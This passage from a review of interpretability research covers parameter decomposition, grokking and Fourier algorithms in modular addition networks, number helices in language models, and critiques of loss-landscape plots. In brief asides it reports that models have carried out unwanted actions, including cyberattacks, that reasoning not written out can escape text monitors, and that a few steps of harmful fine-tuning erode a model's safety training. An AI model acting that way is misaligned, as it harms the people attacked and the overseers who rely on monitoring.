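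The researchers applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It divided 24 matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 of which were in use. The model needed an average of 205 subcomponents at each position in a text. The number of subcomponents in use stayed about the same when the researchers allowed the method more of them, which suggests that it reflects something about the model and not just the settings.

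Many of the subcomponents had recognizable roles. One pair caused several attention heads to attend to recent tokens. Ablating one member of the pair greatly reduced this attention, while ablating others had little effect. Another pair linked the word "it" to later forms of "to be", as in "it is". This pair also linked verbs to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, so calling it a detector for the phrase would slightly overstate how specific it is. Braun and colleagues also used what they had learned to edit the weights that predict emoticons.

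Keeping only the necessary pieces makes the model noticeably worse. The table compares the loss of several versions with that of the original model, and shows what fraction of its training the original had completed when it reached each version's loss.

| Version of the model | Loss | Share of the original's training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents kept | 2.72 | 82% |
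| Unnecessary subcomponents weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with any measured importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The increases in loss look small, but late in training even a small improvement takes a great deal of computation. A version that uses only the pieces marked as important performs like the original did after about a tenth of its training, so the explanation leaves out much of what the model learned later. In the adversarial test, the generated text still made some sense after 20 steps of searching for damaging removals, but after 160 steps it had little relation to the original's. Braun and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search would not necessarily be desirable.

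A reader can survey about 10,000 pieces far more easily than 50 million virtual weights, but still has to work out how the pieces interact. In one attention layer, 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces make 720 possible pairs, and the strength of each pair can vary with the head and the distance between tokens.

### A change of priorities at Anthropic

Complete decomposition of models is no longer the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team, which produced the study of interference weights. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained in December that the team had long tried to understand models fully by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of detail.

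Lindsey's reasons are about urgency. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more. Models have also carried out unwanted actions, including cyberattacks on real systems, and investigators want to know what led to them. Neither reason shows that full decomposition is impossible. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

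Cammarata is more hopeful about reading networks directly. If most neurons are readable as they are, the ends of a connection are easier to label. But that would not remove the weight from the token "IN" to the token "utions", which runs through the residual stream and involves no neuron.

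## A network that adds numbers, seen through its Fourier components

Turner and colleagues suspected that a model's connections would be easier to read in better-chosen units. Researchers found such units for one small transformer that adds numbers. Its weights look like noise until one rewrites them as a few waves.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained the network on addition modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. If a sum is 113 or more, 113 is subtracted from it, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs. It receives each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 8 comes after 7.

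The network had memorized its training pairs by about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but it still got most of the held-out test pairs wrong. Around epoch 10,000, its accuracy on them rose steeply to almost 100%. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported this kind of delay and gave it its name. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularization, and that the delay disappeared with enough training data. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic-like tasks.

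### Why the weights look like noise

The network's first weight matrix, the embedding, holds 128 weights for each of the 113 numbers, so a heatmap of it has 113 columns and 128 rows.

In the trained network, each row is roughly a sum of a few waves running across the columns, with different strengths and starting points. One wave completes 14 cycles over the 113 columns, so it repeats about every eight columns. The others complete 35, 41, 42 and 52 cycles and repeat every two or three columns. Neighbouring squares therefore jump between light and dark, and a viewer sees no pattern.

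A Fourier transform separates the waves. It measures frequency *k* in one row by multiplying the weight in each column *n* by cos(2π*kn*/113), adding up the products, and doing the same with the sine. The products build up if the row contains a wave of that frequency and mostly cancel otherwise. Nanda and colleagues did this for frequencies 1 to 56 (higher ones only repeat the same waves) and combined the 128 rows into one norm per frequency, much as Goedecke combined 32 neurons into one square of a game board.

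In the embedding, only six frequencies had a norm clearly above zero. The later parts of the network made significant use of five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which the researchers called the key frequencies, and hardly used the sixth.

If the matrix held independent random numbers, all 56 norms would be nearly equal, varying by about 5%, so the plotting method can't have produced six tall bars in an otherwise empty chart. Four more training runs with different random seeds also gave sparse charts, each with three or four key frequencies, though the frequencies differed from run to run.

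### One sum, worked through

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. At frequency 14, adding 1 to a number rotates its angle by 14 × 360°/113 ≈ 44.6°. The number 100 lands at 140.2° after twelve full turns, and 20 lands at 172.0° after two. The embedding stores each angle as its cosine and sine, (−0.768, 0.640) for 100 and (−0.990, 0.139) for 20.

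Two school identities give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

cos(*α* + *β*) = cos *α* cos *β* − sin *α* sin *β* = 0.760 − 0.089 ≈ 0.67

sin(*α* + *β*) = sin *α* cos *β* + cos *α* sin *β* = −0.634 − 0.107 ≈ −0.74

These are the cosine and sine of 312.2°, which is the angle for 7. The network never has to subtract 113, because 113 steps make exactly 14 full turns and bring the angle back to where it was.

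Finally, every candidate answer *c* gets a score equal to the cosine of the difference between its own angle and 312.2°. By another identity, this is 0.67 times the cosine of *c*'s angle plus −0.74 times its sine, so a layer of fixed weights can compute it. The score peaks at 1 for the right answer, 7, but 15 gets 0.998 because eight steps of 44.6° come close to a full turn. Adding the scores from other frequencies separates the two answers. The table shows the totals, counting each frequency equally.

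| Candidate | Frequency 14 alone | 14 and 35 | All five key frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (correct) | 1.000 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| 8 | 0.712 | 0.35 | −1.97 |
| 15 | 0.998 | 0.01 | 1.40 |
| 23 | 0.994 | 1.96 | 2.59 |

The right answer gets a full point from every frequency, while a wrong answer can get nearly a full point from one or two but gets less from the others.

### Removing the waves

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by ablation. They applied a Fourier transform to the network's output scores and deleted chosen frequencies. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, while deleting any of the others did no harm. When they deleted everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. The loss was already tiny before the deletion, so the improvement has no practical value, but it means the rest of the output was noise. In the four other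 runs, removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, which is worse than the loss of about 4.7 from guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

For 433 of the network's 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency could largely reproduce the activations. Replacing all 433 with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Few of the pictures in earlier sections came with such a complete replacement for part of the network.

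### What happened before the jump

The researchers ran the same ablations on checkpoints to get two progress measures, numbers that change gradually while a new ability forms. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the output. It falls once the wave method starts to work, even if memorized answers still dominate the output. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are removed. It stays low while the network relies on memorized answers and rises as it comes to depend on the waves.

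| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Still high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

For 8,000 epochs, the ordinary curves were almost flat while the network built the method it ended up using. Test accuracy jumped only during cleanup, when weight decay removed the memorized answers. Weight decay favours the wave method because it needs smaller weights than memorization does.

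*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes a later, similar account in which a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit compete under weight decay. Experiments confirmed two effects that this account had predicted, including "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalized goes back to memorizing when training continues on too little data.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, traced the waves back to the starting weights. Any list of random weights is a mixture of all the frequencies, each at low strength. They proved that in a two-layer network these frequencies compete within each neuron, and that the winner is usually one that starts out strong and well aligned between the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. This would explain why different seeds develop different key frequencies.

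*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) claims more boldly that grokking only sharpens an algorithm already present. It took networks that scored 0.40% because so many of their training labels were wrong, extracted the offsets of their waves, and used these offsets to build idealized networks, which scored 95.8%. The offsets clearly hold useful information, but researchers designed the idealized networks knowing what a working network looks like. Rebuilding from an untrained network in the same way would show how much of the 95.8% comes from the design.

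### The clock and the pizza

When the embedding's waves are plotted at one frequency, each number's cosine and sine place it on a circle. The network appears to add numbers by adding their angles, like moving a hand around a clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this the Clock algorithm and found that networks with equally good circles could be adding in a different way.

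Their alternative, the Pizza algorithm, averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour dial, the average of 3 and 5 lies towards 4 o'clock. The average of 9 and 11 lies towards 10 o'clock, on the opposite side of the same line through the centre. Both pairs add up to 8 on the dial, and so does every other pair whose average falls on that line. The network therefore only has to identify which line the average is on to find the sum.

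This method has a weakness. The averages of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 both fall exactly at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. In general, the further apart the two inputs are on the dial, the weaker the signal. If *w* is the angle of one step, the two algorithms give these scores:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Zhong and colleagues used the extra factor to tell the Clock and Pizza algorithms apart in networks trained on addition modulo 59. In a transformer whose attention they fixed at a constant value, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the outputs for each circle, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. The scores for correct answers depended strongly on the difference between the inputs, as the Pizza formula requires. In a transformer with ordinary attention, the scores depended much less on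 that difference.

The fixed-attention network also had circles that contributed little. Three of its six were enough for 99.7% accuracy, while the other three alone gave 16.7%. Someone looking only at the embedding would have had no reason to think one set mattered more than the other.

Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task met the researchers' standard for circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The standard was strict, so some of the others may still have used waves in a less tidy form.

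### One algorithm or several

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that these networks have more in common than the circles and pizzas suggest. They examined transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. In the first layer, nearly every neuron's input was close to the sum of one wave in *a* and one wave in *b* at the same frequency. Replacing these inputs with the fitted waves kept accuracy at 100% across a wide range of training settings.

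Squaring a sum of waves produces the products that the identities require, such as cos *α* cos *β*, because (*x* + *y*)² = *x*² + 2*xy* + *y*². A ReLU has a partly similar effect. When He and colleagues replaced the ReLU in a trained network with squaring, the network still got every answer right. When they used cubing, which unlike squaring gives *x* and −*x* different outputs, accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

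McCracken and colleagues describe the common method as an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and only the right answer is in every set. In the table above, for example, frequency 14 left 7, 15 and 23 nearly tied. They therefore predicted that the number of frequencies would grow with the logarithm of the modulus, and their measurements matched the prediction.

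Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and argued that the Clock does not occur in practice. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' Clock and Pizza networks and plotted the inputs to the neurons of one frequency along their directions of greatest variation, found with PCA. Both plots showed the same filled disc, the shape you get by adding two points on a circle, and hundreds of newly trained networks followed the same pattern.

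This is good evidence that the two kinds of network share a first stage. But Zhong and colleagues did measure a difference in the outputs, so the networks may still finish the calculation differently. McCracken and colleagues allow for this, since their algorithm is a template that different circuits can carry out. The key frequencies and the ablation results for Nanda and colleagues' network hold in either case, but how that network combines the two angles is still disputed.

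*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also found periodic features, along with grokking, in a very different kind of model, an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

### Circles and helices in language models

Language models learn from ordinary text, where addition rarely wraps around. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) nevertheless reports periodic patterns in how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent numbers. The models' activations for the numbers 0 to 99 fit a helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers.

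To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran it on an addition problem and replaced its activation for the first number with the helix's value for a different number. If the model relies on the helix, its score for the sum with the replacement number should rise. The score rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the replacement number's complete activation and 3.09 when they used a polynomial curve with as many terms as the helix. As a control, a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

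The helix therefore passed a demanding test for addition, but it did worse than a generic PCA summary on three of five other tasks, including division. The researchers also concluded that the models use the Clock algorithm. The evidence for this is weaker, because they could not isolate the step that combines the angles, and a circle is compatible with more than one way of adding.

Other models have waves they could not use in this way. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found Fourier peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in transformers, older kinds of language model and classical word embeddings, which are fixed lists of numbers computed from text. A simple linear classifier could read off a number's remainder in only some of them. For example, a single cosine with period 10 produces a sharp peak but has the same value for 1 and 9, so nobody could recover the last digit from it.

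Days and months also form circles inside language models. An earlier study found this for the days of the week, which suggests a continuous dial like the one in the addition network. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes that the circle is continuous. It measured how the model's reading of the day changes around the circle and found the reading more sensitive between days than at them, as expected if the model switches from one day to the next in the gaps.

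A model's representations of the months can form a circle without any calculation. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) traces the circle to which words appear together in text. The circle survived even when the researchers deleted every co-occurrence of one month with another, because seasonal words still linked neighbouring months. Such a circle is therefore no evidence that a model counts months by moving around it.

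### How much the researchers had to know

The Fourier chart of the addition network depends on putting the columns in order from 0 to 112. Someone who had the same weights without the number labels, and arranged the columns at random, would get a nearly flat chart. The researchers also had to think to look for waves, which is a natural idea for anyone who knows that modular addition wraps around.

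The researchers did not know the network's method in advance, though. The project started when one of them, Tom Lieberum, noticed surprising periodicity inside a small model, and Nanda then worked out the algorithm from the weights. They knew from the task which order to use and which functions to try, but the ablations could have proved them wrong.

The progress measures needed more hindsight, because Nanda and colleagues chose the key frequencies from the finished network and then went back to the earlier checkpoints. They point out that a version could track all 56 frequencies instead, but it would still work only for this task. They also had no way to predict when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes working backwards from the finished mechanism as the usual practice.

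He and colleagues' analysis also writes the weights as waves from the start. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that this assumes waves suit the task. Waves can represent modular addition, but this does not explain why training should find them. The paper tries to explain that from the training data.

Knowing the mathematics can also make a wrong explanation convincing. McCracken and colleagues describe an example from research on networks that combine permutations (reorderings of a list) instead of adding numbers. One group extended the rotation idea to permutations and reported that networks used it. A second group, drawing on the same branch of algebra, trained networks under identical conditions and found that they relied instead on cosets, which are sets of related permutations.

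## Loss landscape plots of networks with and without skip connections

A loss landscape plot shows how the loss changes when all the weights move together. The best-known example is a pair of surfaces for ResNet-56, an image classifier with 56 layers. The standard network, which has skip connections, has a smooth, bowl-shaped surface, while the same design without them has a surface full of peaks and ravines. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) drew the pair in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* to explain why skip connections make very deep networks easier to train.

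A skip connection adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output, so a block that would compute *F*(*x*) computes *x* + *F*(*x*) instead, as in the residual stream of a transformer. Skip connections help gradients reach the early layers. In a simplified network with one number per layer, the gradient for an early weight is multiplied by the slope of every later block. If *F* has a slope of 0.1, ten plain blocks shrink the gradient to a ten-billionth of its size. With skip connections, each block has a slope of 1.1, and ten of them multiply the gradient by about 2.6.

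### How to cut a slice

ResNet-56 has 855,770 weights, so its loss landscape has 855,770 dimensions. A surface plot has room for two. The researcher picks two directions, *δ* and *η*, each a list with one number for every weight, and plots

*f*(*α*, *β*) = *L*(*θ*\* + *αδ* + *βη*),

where *θ*\* is the list of trained weights and *L* is the loss. For every point (*α*, *β*) on a grid, the program shifts all the weights by these amounts, runs the network on the training images and records the loss. The trained network sits at the centre, (0, 0). Li and colleagues filled *δ* and *η* with random numbers.

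The length of these directions matters because of the rescaling symmetry from the first section. Adding 1 to every weight hardly affects a network with weights around 100 and wrecks an equivalent one with weights around 0.1. Li and colleagues therefore introduced filter normalization. They scaled the part of the random direction that belongs to each filter until it had the same norm as the trained filter:

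*dᵢⱼ* ← (*dᵢⱼ* / ‖*dᵢⱼ*‖) · ‖*θᵢⱼ*‖

Here *i* is the layer and *j* the filter. In an ordinary layer, a filter is the set of weights leading into one neuron.

In the six-weight network, the first neuron's incoming weights are (1, −1), with norm 1.41. A random direction of (0.6, 0.8) has norm 1, so filter normalization scales it to (0.85, 1.13) to match the norm of the weights. If the first layer is multiplied by 10, the normalized direction becomes (8.5, 11.3). A step of *α* = 0.1 therefore changes the neuron's incoming weights by a tenth of their norm in both versions.

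This removes the effect of rescaling whole layers, but not of rescaling single neurons. Suppose the right answer for the input (2, 1) is 4, so the loss is zero, and the slice moves both outgoing weights by equal amounts. With filter normalization, the loss rises as 22.5*α*² for the original network and for the version with both layers rescaled. It rises as about 75*α*² for the version with only the first neuron rescaled, although all three compute the same function. The problem matters less for Li and colleagues' networks because they use batch normalization, which brings each filter's output to a standard spread, so the size of a filter has no effect on the network's output.

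### The minimum that looked sharper until weight decay was on

Before turning to skip connections, Li and colleagues showed that an unnormalized plot can be badly misleading. Many researchers believed that training with small batches leads to flat minima, which generalize well to new data, and that training with large batches leads to sharp minima, which generalize worse. Li and colleagues trained VGG-9, a nine-layer classifier, twice on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One run used batches of 128 images and the other used batches of 8,192. They plotted the loss along the straight line through the two solutions.

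Without weight decay, the small-batch minimum looked wide and the large-batch minimum sharp, as expected. With weight decay, the large-batch minimum looked much flatter than the small-batch one. The small-batch minimum generalized better in both cases, so apparent sharpness did not predict generalization.

The scale of the weights explains the reversal. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one pass takes about 390 steps with the small batch and 6 or 7 with the large one. Without weight decay, the weights grew steadily, and the small-batch network ended up with larger weights because it took far more steps. With weight decay, the extra steps shrank its weights below those of the large-batch network. The same shift has a larger effect on small weights, so the network with the smaller weights looked sharper in each plot, even though batch normalization makes the scale irrelevant to the network's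 output.

ResNet-56 posed the same puzzle. These are its test errors with two training methods, plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam:

| Training method | Weight decay | Batch of 128 | Batch of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | None | 8.26% | 13.93% |
| SGD | 0.0005 | 5.89% | 10.59% |
| Adam | None | 9.55% | 14.30% |
| Adam | 0.0005 | 7.67% | 12.36% |

When Li and colleagues redrew the VGG-9 plots with filter normalization, most of the difference in sharpness disappeared. The large-batch minima still looked slightly sharper, and sharpness now correlated with test error. Normalizing whole layers instead of filters worked less well, and in one case the network with the higher test error had the flatter plot.

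Li and colleagues also used this match with test error as evidence that filter normalization is the right way to draw the plots, so the match isn't independent evidence that flat minima generalize better. A fairer test would use new networks chosen after the method was fixed.

### What the ResNet surfaces got right

Li and colleagues removed the skip connections from ResNets with 20, 56 and 110 layers and plotted filter-normalized slices of the loss surface around the trained networks. At 20 layers, the plots with and without skip connections looked much alike. At 56 layers, the plot without skip connections had large regions where the downhill direction did not point towards the centre, and at 110 layers it was rougher still. With skip connections, the innermost contour had almost the same size and shape at 20 and 110 layers. Networks with more filters per layer also had smoother surfaces.

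This ordering matches what happens in training. The deeper networks without skip connections needed a starting step size of 0.01 instead of 0.1, and SGD could not train a 156-layer one even with very small steps. The networks with smoother surfaces also had lower test error. However, this was not a new prediction, because researchers already knew that skip connections help very deep networks.

Li and colleagues also proposed a reason why some of these networks train more easily than others. An untrained classifier typically starts with a loss below 2.5 on this task (guessing evenly among ten classes gives about 2.3). In the easily trained networks, the smooth bowl rises to a loss of 4 or more, so they argued that training starts inside it and never reaches the rough region. In the deep networks without skip connections, the rough region begins at a lower loss, and training may start there.

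The explanation's weak point is that two places with the same loss can have different surroundings. The plots show a small patch around the trained network, and random starting weights almost certainly lie far outside that plane. Plotting slices around the starting weights would test the explanation more directly. The failed 156-layer run is consistent with the explanation, but shrinking gradients like those in the ten-block example could also have caused the failure.

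One referee in NeurIPS's reviews of *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2018) found the conclusions helpful but complained that they "stayed on an eyeball based analysis". On the University of Maryland's web page of the same name (2018), written for a wider audience, the researchers say that skip connections cause a dramatic "convexification" of the landscape. A convex surface curves upwards in every direction, like a bowl. The paper has a section warning against concluding this from a two-dimensional plot, but the web page leaves out that warning.

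In *Visualization and Analysis of the Loss Landscape in Graph Neural Networks*, Moustafa, Kummer and colleagues (2025) redrew the ResNet-56 pair and again got a rough surface without skip connections and a smooth one with them. They compared this pair with one for graph networks, which learn from data such as citation links. Adding connections similar to skip connections gave the graph network's surface a clearer bowl. Without them, the surface was noisy and rather flat, which the researchers attribute to the network making the same prediction for many different items. A network that fails to tell its inputs apart can therefore have a flat surface.

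### Why a saddle point looks like a bowl

At a saddle point, the loss surface curves up in some directions and down in others, as on a mountain pass. A network there can still lower its loss by moving in a downward direction, but random slices of the surface almost never show one.

The curvatures at a point come from the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues, *κ*₁, *κ*₂ and so on, are the curvatures along a special set of perpendicular directions. For a direction of length 1 with components *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on along these, the curvature is

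*κ*₁*c*₁² + *κ*₂*c*₂² + …

Because the squares add up to 1, this is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. A random direction in a space with many dimensions has a small component along each eigenvector, so its curvature is close to the plain average of the eigenvalues.

Suppose a network has a million weights, with a curvature of −1 in 1,000 directions and +0.01 in the other 999,000. The average curvature is (−1,000 + 9,990) / 1,000,000, or about +0.009. The curvature along a random direction typically differs from this average by only about 0.00005, so almost every random slice looks like a bowl. Yet moving a distance of 1 along any of the 1,000 negative-curvature directions would lower the loss by 0.5, while moving that far in a random direction would raise it by 0.0045. Filter normalization gives some directions more weight in the average, but it doesn't aim the slice at the directions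 where the loss falls.

Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, measured how often random slices fail to show a saddle. For an artificial saddle with somewhat more upward than downward directions, only about 0.5% of 10,000 random slices looked like a saddle. Even when upward and downward directions were equally common and equally steep, about a quarter of the slices did not look like one.

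Li and colleagues knew about the averaging, so they checked for downward directions it might hide. At each point of their plots, they computed the largest and the most negative eigenvalue and mapped the ratio of the two. The negative eigenvalues were large in the rough regions but tiny relative to the positive ones in the smooth regions. For DenseNet, another design with many skip connections, they stayed below 1% of the size of the positive ones over a large area. The regions that looked smooth therefore had no downward curvature comparable to their steepest upward curvature.

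Small negative eigenvalues can still matter. Böttcher and Wheeler computed eigenvalues of −16.4 and 5,007.9 for a trained ResNet-56. The ratio is only 0.3%, in line with Li and colleagues' maps, but the network was at a saddle point, while a filter-normalized random slice showed a minimum. Following the downward direction improved the loss only slightly. In DenseNet-121, the eigenvalues were −109.1 and 1,937.5, and following the downward direction cut the training loss by more than a factor of ten, which no random slice had indicated. The new weights fit the training data more closely but did badly on test images.

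The jagged plot of the network without skip connections is stronger evidence about the full landscape than the smooth plot of the network with them. Any slice through a convex surface is also convex, so the hollows and ridges in the jagged plot prove that the full landscape is not convex. The bowl in the smooth plot doesn't prove that the other landscape is convex, because the loss could still curve downward in directions outside the slice.

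### Straight lines between two sets of weights

A simpler plot shows the loss along a straight line from the starting weights to the trained ones. Each point on the line is (1 − *α*) times the starting weights plus *α* times the trained weights. In 2014, Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe found that the loss fell steadily along this line for several networks trained on handwritten digits, and concluded that such tasks are relatively easy to optimize. Other researchers adopted both the method and the conclusion.

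*Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2021) identified several ways of training that reliably produce networks whose loss does not fall steadily along the straight line from starting point to solution. When the loss does fall steadily, it also does so on lines to the solution from unrelated random starting points. The fall therefore can't be evidence of an easy route from the original starting point, and training doesn't follow the straight line in any case.

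Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, tested whether the shape of the line plot predicts how well the network does on new images. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, changed one aspect of training at a time, and repeated most settings ten times. In the standard setting, the loss stayed near that of random guessing for most of the line and dropped only near the end. The table shows some of the changes. A barrier is a stretch of the line where the loss rises.

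| Change to training | Loss along the line | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on a large photograph collection | No barrier | Better |
| Starting from the top of a barrier found earlier | No barrier | Better |
| Fewer training images | No barrier | Worse |
| No batch normalization | No barrier | Worse |
| More weight decay | Plateau | Worse |
| Constant step size of 0.01, compared with 0.1 or 0.001 | Plateau | Better |

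Vlaar and Frankle found no reliable relationship overall between barriers and how good the network is. Lines without barriers went with better networks when they tried pre-training, but with worse networks when they tried smaller training sets. They also rejected the idea that barriers appear when the weights move far, because the largest constant step size, which should move them furthest, produced no barrier.

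A plot of the loss along a line between two trained networks is no easier to interpret. Halfway between the six-weight network and its copy with the neurons swapped, both neurons have incoming weights (0.75, 0) and outgoing weight 1.5, so the blend's output doesn't depend on x₂. For the input (0, 2), the blend outputs 0, while both originals output 2. If the originals are always right, the plot shows two perfect solutions separated by a barrier that comes only from the order of the neurons. Ainsworth and colleagues removed such barriers between separately trained classifiers with the matching method described in the first section.

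Even without matching, a curved path may avoid the barrier. For example, the loss (*x*² + *y*² − 1)² is zero at (1, 0) and at (−1, 0). The straight line between these points passes through (0, 0), where the loss is 1, but the loss is zero everywhere on the circle of radius 1. In 2018, two groups, led by Draxler and by Garipov, found similar curves for real networks by adjusting the path between two separately trained solutions to lower the loss along it. The loss stayed low and nearly constant along the resulting curves. Researchers call the existence of such paths mode connectivity. The review in Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026), *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, describes it as a robust finding, which suggests that solutions are parts of connected low-loss regions rather than the bottoms of separate valleys. Line plots often show separate valleys only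 because they follow a straight line between solutions.

### Do flat minima generalize better?

One argument for flat minima is that the test images differ from the training images, so the minimum of the test loss is probably a short distance from the minimum of the training loss. If that distance is 0.1, a network at the training minimum exceeds the lowest test loss by half the curvature times 0.1². The difference is 0.5 for a curvature of 100 and 0.005 for a curvature of 1.

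The strongest objection is that rescaling a network's weights can make minima that generalize well arbitrarily sharp, as Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017. For example, if a network has two weights and the loss (1 − *w*₁*w*₂)², every pair of weights with a product of 1 is a perfect solution and computes the same function. The largest curvature at such a point is 2(*w*₁² + *w*₂²), which is 4 for the weights (1, 1) and about 200 for (10, 0.1), so the second solution is about fifty times as sharp as the first.

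*Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Kamber and Parhi, 2025) proved an exact formula for the largest curvature in a much broader case, networks with any number of layers but no ReLU, trained to reproduce a target matrix. With two layers, the flattest solutions are those whose weight matrices can stretch an input by the same maximum factor, as with the weights (1, 1). Sharpness in these networks therefore depends partly on how the weights are divided between layers, which doesn't affect generalization.

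Sharpness may still be useful in practice despite Dinh and colleagues' result, since training may rarely produce such lopsided weights. In a large 2020 comparison, Jiang and colleagues found that a sharpness measure correlated more strongly with generalization than any other measure they tried. In 2023, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested measures designed to ignore rescaling on newer networks, including transformers, and found that these measures did not correlate well with generalization. The measures correlated instead with training settings such as the step size, which can help or hurt generalization depending on the task. This would explain the conflicting results, because if the networks in a study differ mainly in a setting that affects both sharpness and test error, the two will correlate even if neither influences the other.

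Researchers still offer flat-looking slices as explanations. *LoopCTR* (2026) describes a model that predicts which items people will click on and passes its data through the same layers several times. Filter-normalized slices showed a broader basin when the model was trained with three passes than with one, and the paper presents this as a geometric explanation for the three-pass model's better performance. That performance was already known when the slices were drawn. One could test the explanation by widening the basin in another way, with the number of passes fixed, and seeing whether performance improves.

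### Slices of language models

The shape of a loss landscape slice for a large language model depends heavily on what the vertical axis measures. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) plots the share of wrong answers on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Along random directions, the plots had a flat floor and steep walls. Small changes to the weights barely changed the scores, but larger ones destroyed every ability tested. The floor was wider in larger models.

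Part of that flatness comes from counting answers as right or wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, and a change to the weights lowers this to 0.6. The model still chooses the right answer, so its score stays the same, but the usual training loss for that answer rises from 0.11 to 0.51. When Chen, Wei and colleagues used the probabilities instead, the surface was smooth, without the sudden walls. They argue that the scoring doesn't fully explain the flatness, because inside the basin the model often worded its response differently and still reached the right answer.

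They also searched for the most harmful direction. When they changed the weights in that direction by the same total amount, the flat floor disappeared and every ability collapsed almost at once. For Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models, they had established with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions leave its safety score intact up to a certain distance. Both results hold for the same weights because harmful directions are too rare to turn up by chance, which is also why random slices miss saddle points.

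A wide basin in a plot along random directions is poor evidence that a model will keep its safety training when someone else trains it further, because someone who wants to damage the model won't choose a direction at random. Ten steps of training on harmful examples moved Qwen2.5-7B in a direction that quickly lowered its safety score, while its mathematics and coding scores held up.

The most productive use of slices here led to a prediction about training. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models with 93 and 170 million parameters and plotted the loss along the same random direction at successive checkpoints. The slices widened early in training, and the largest Hessian eigenvalues fell sharply. A step size that suits a wide valley can overshoot in a narrow one, so the widening would explain why training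 needs a warmup, a period when the step size gradually rises to its peak. It also implies that a higher peak needs a longer warmup.

Zhou and colleagues tested this by varying the peak step size and the warmup length. The best warmup length grew in proportion to the peak for peaks from about 0.0005 to 0.004, but not at 0.008. The slices had thus led to a rule that held over an eightfold range of peak step sizes, which is more than most landscape plots have done.

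These slices were not filter-normalized, so larger weights alone could have widened them. This is not a flaw when the question is about step sizes, because training moves the actual weights and will overshoot in a steep valley whatever made it steep. It is a bigger problem for the paper's second finding, that later in training small batches produce wider basins and large batches deeper ones. Weight decay reversed the same kind of comparison for VGG-9, so this finding needs a check on the size of the weights.

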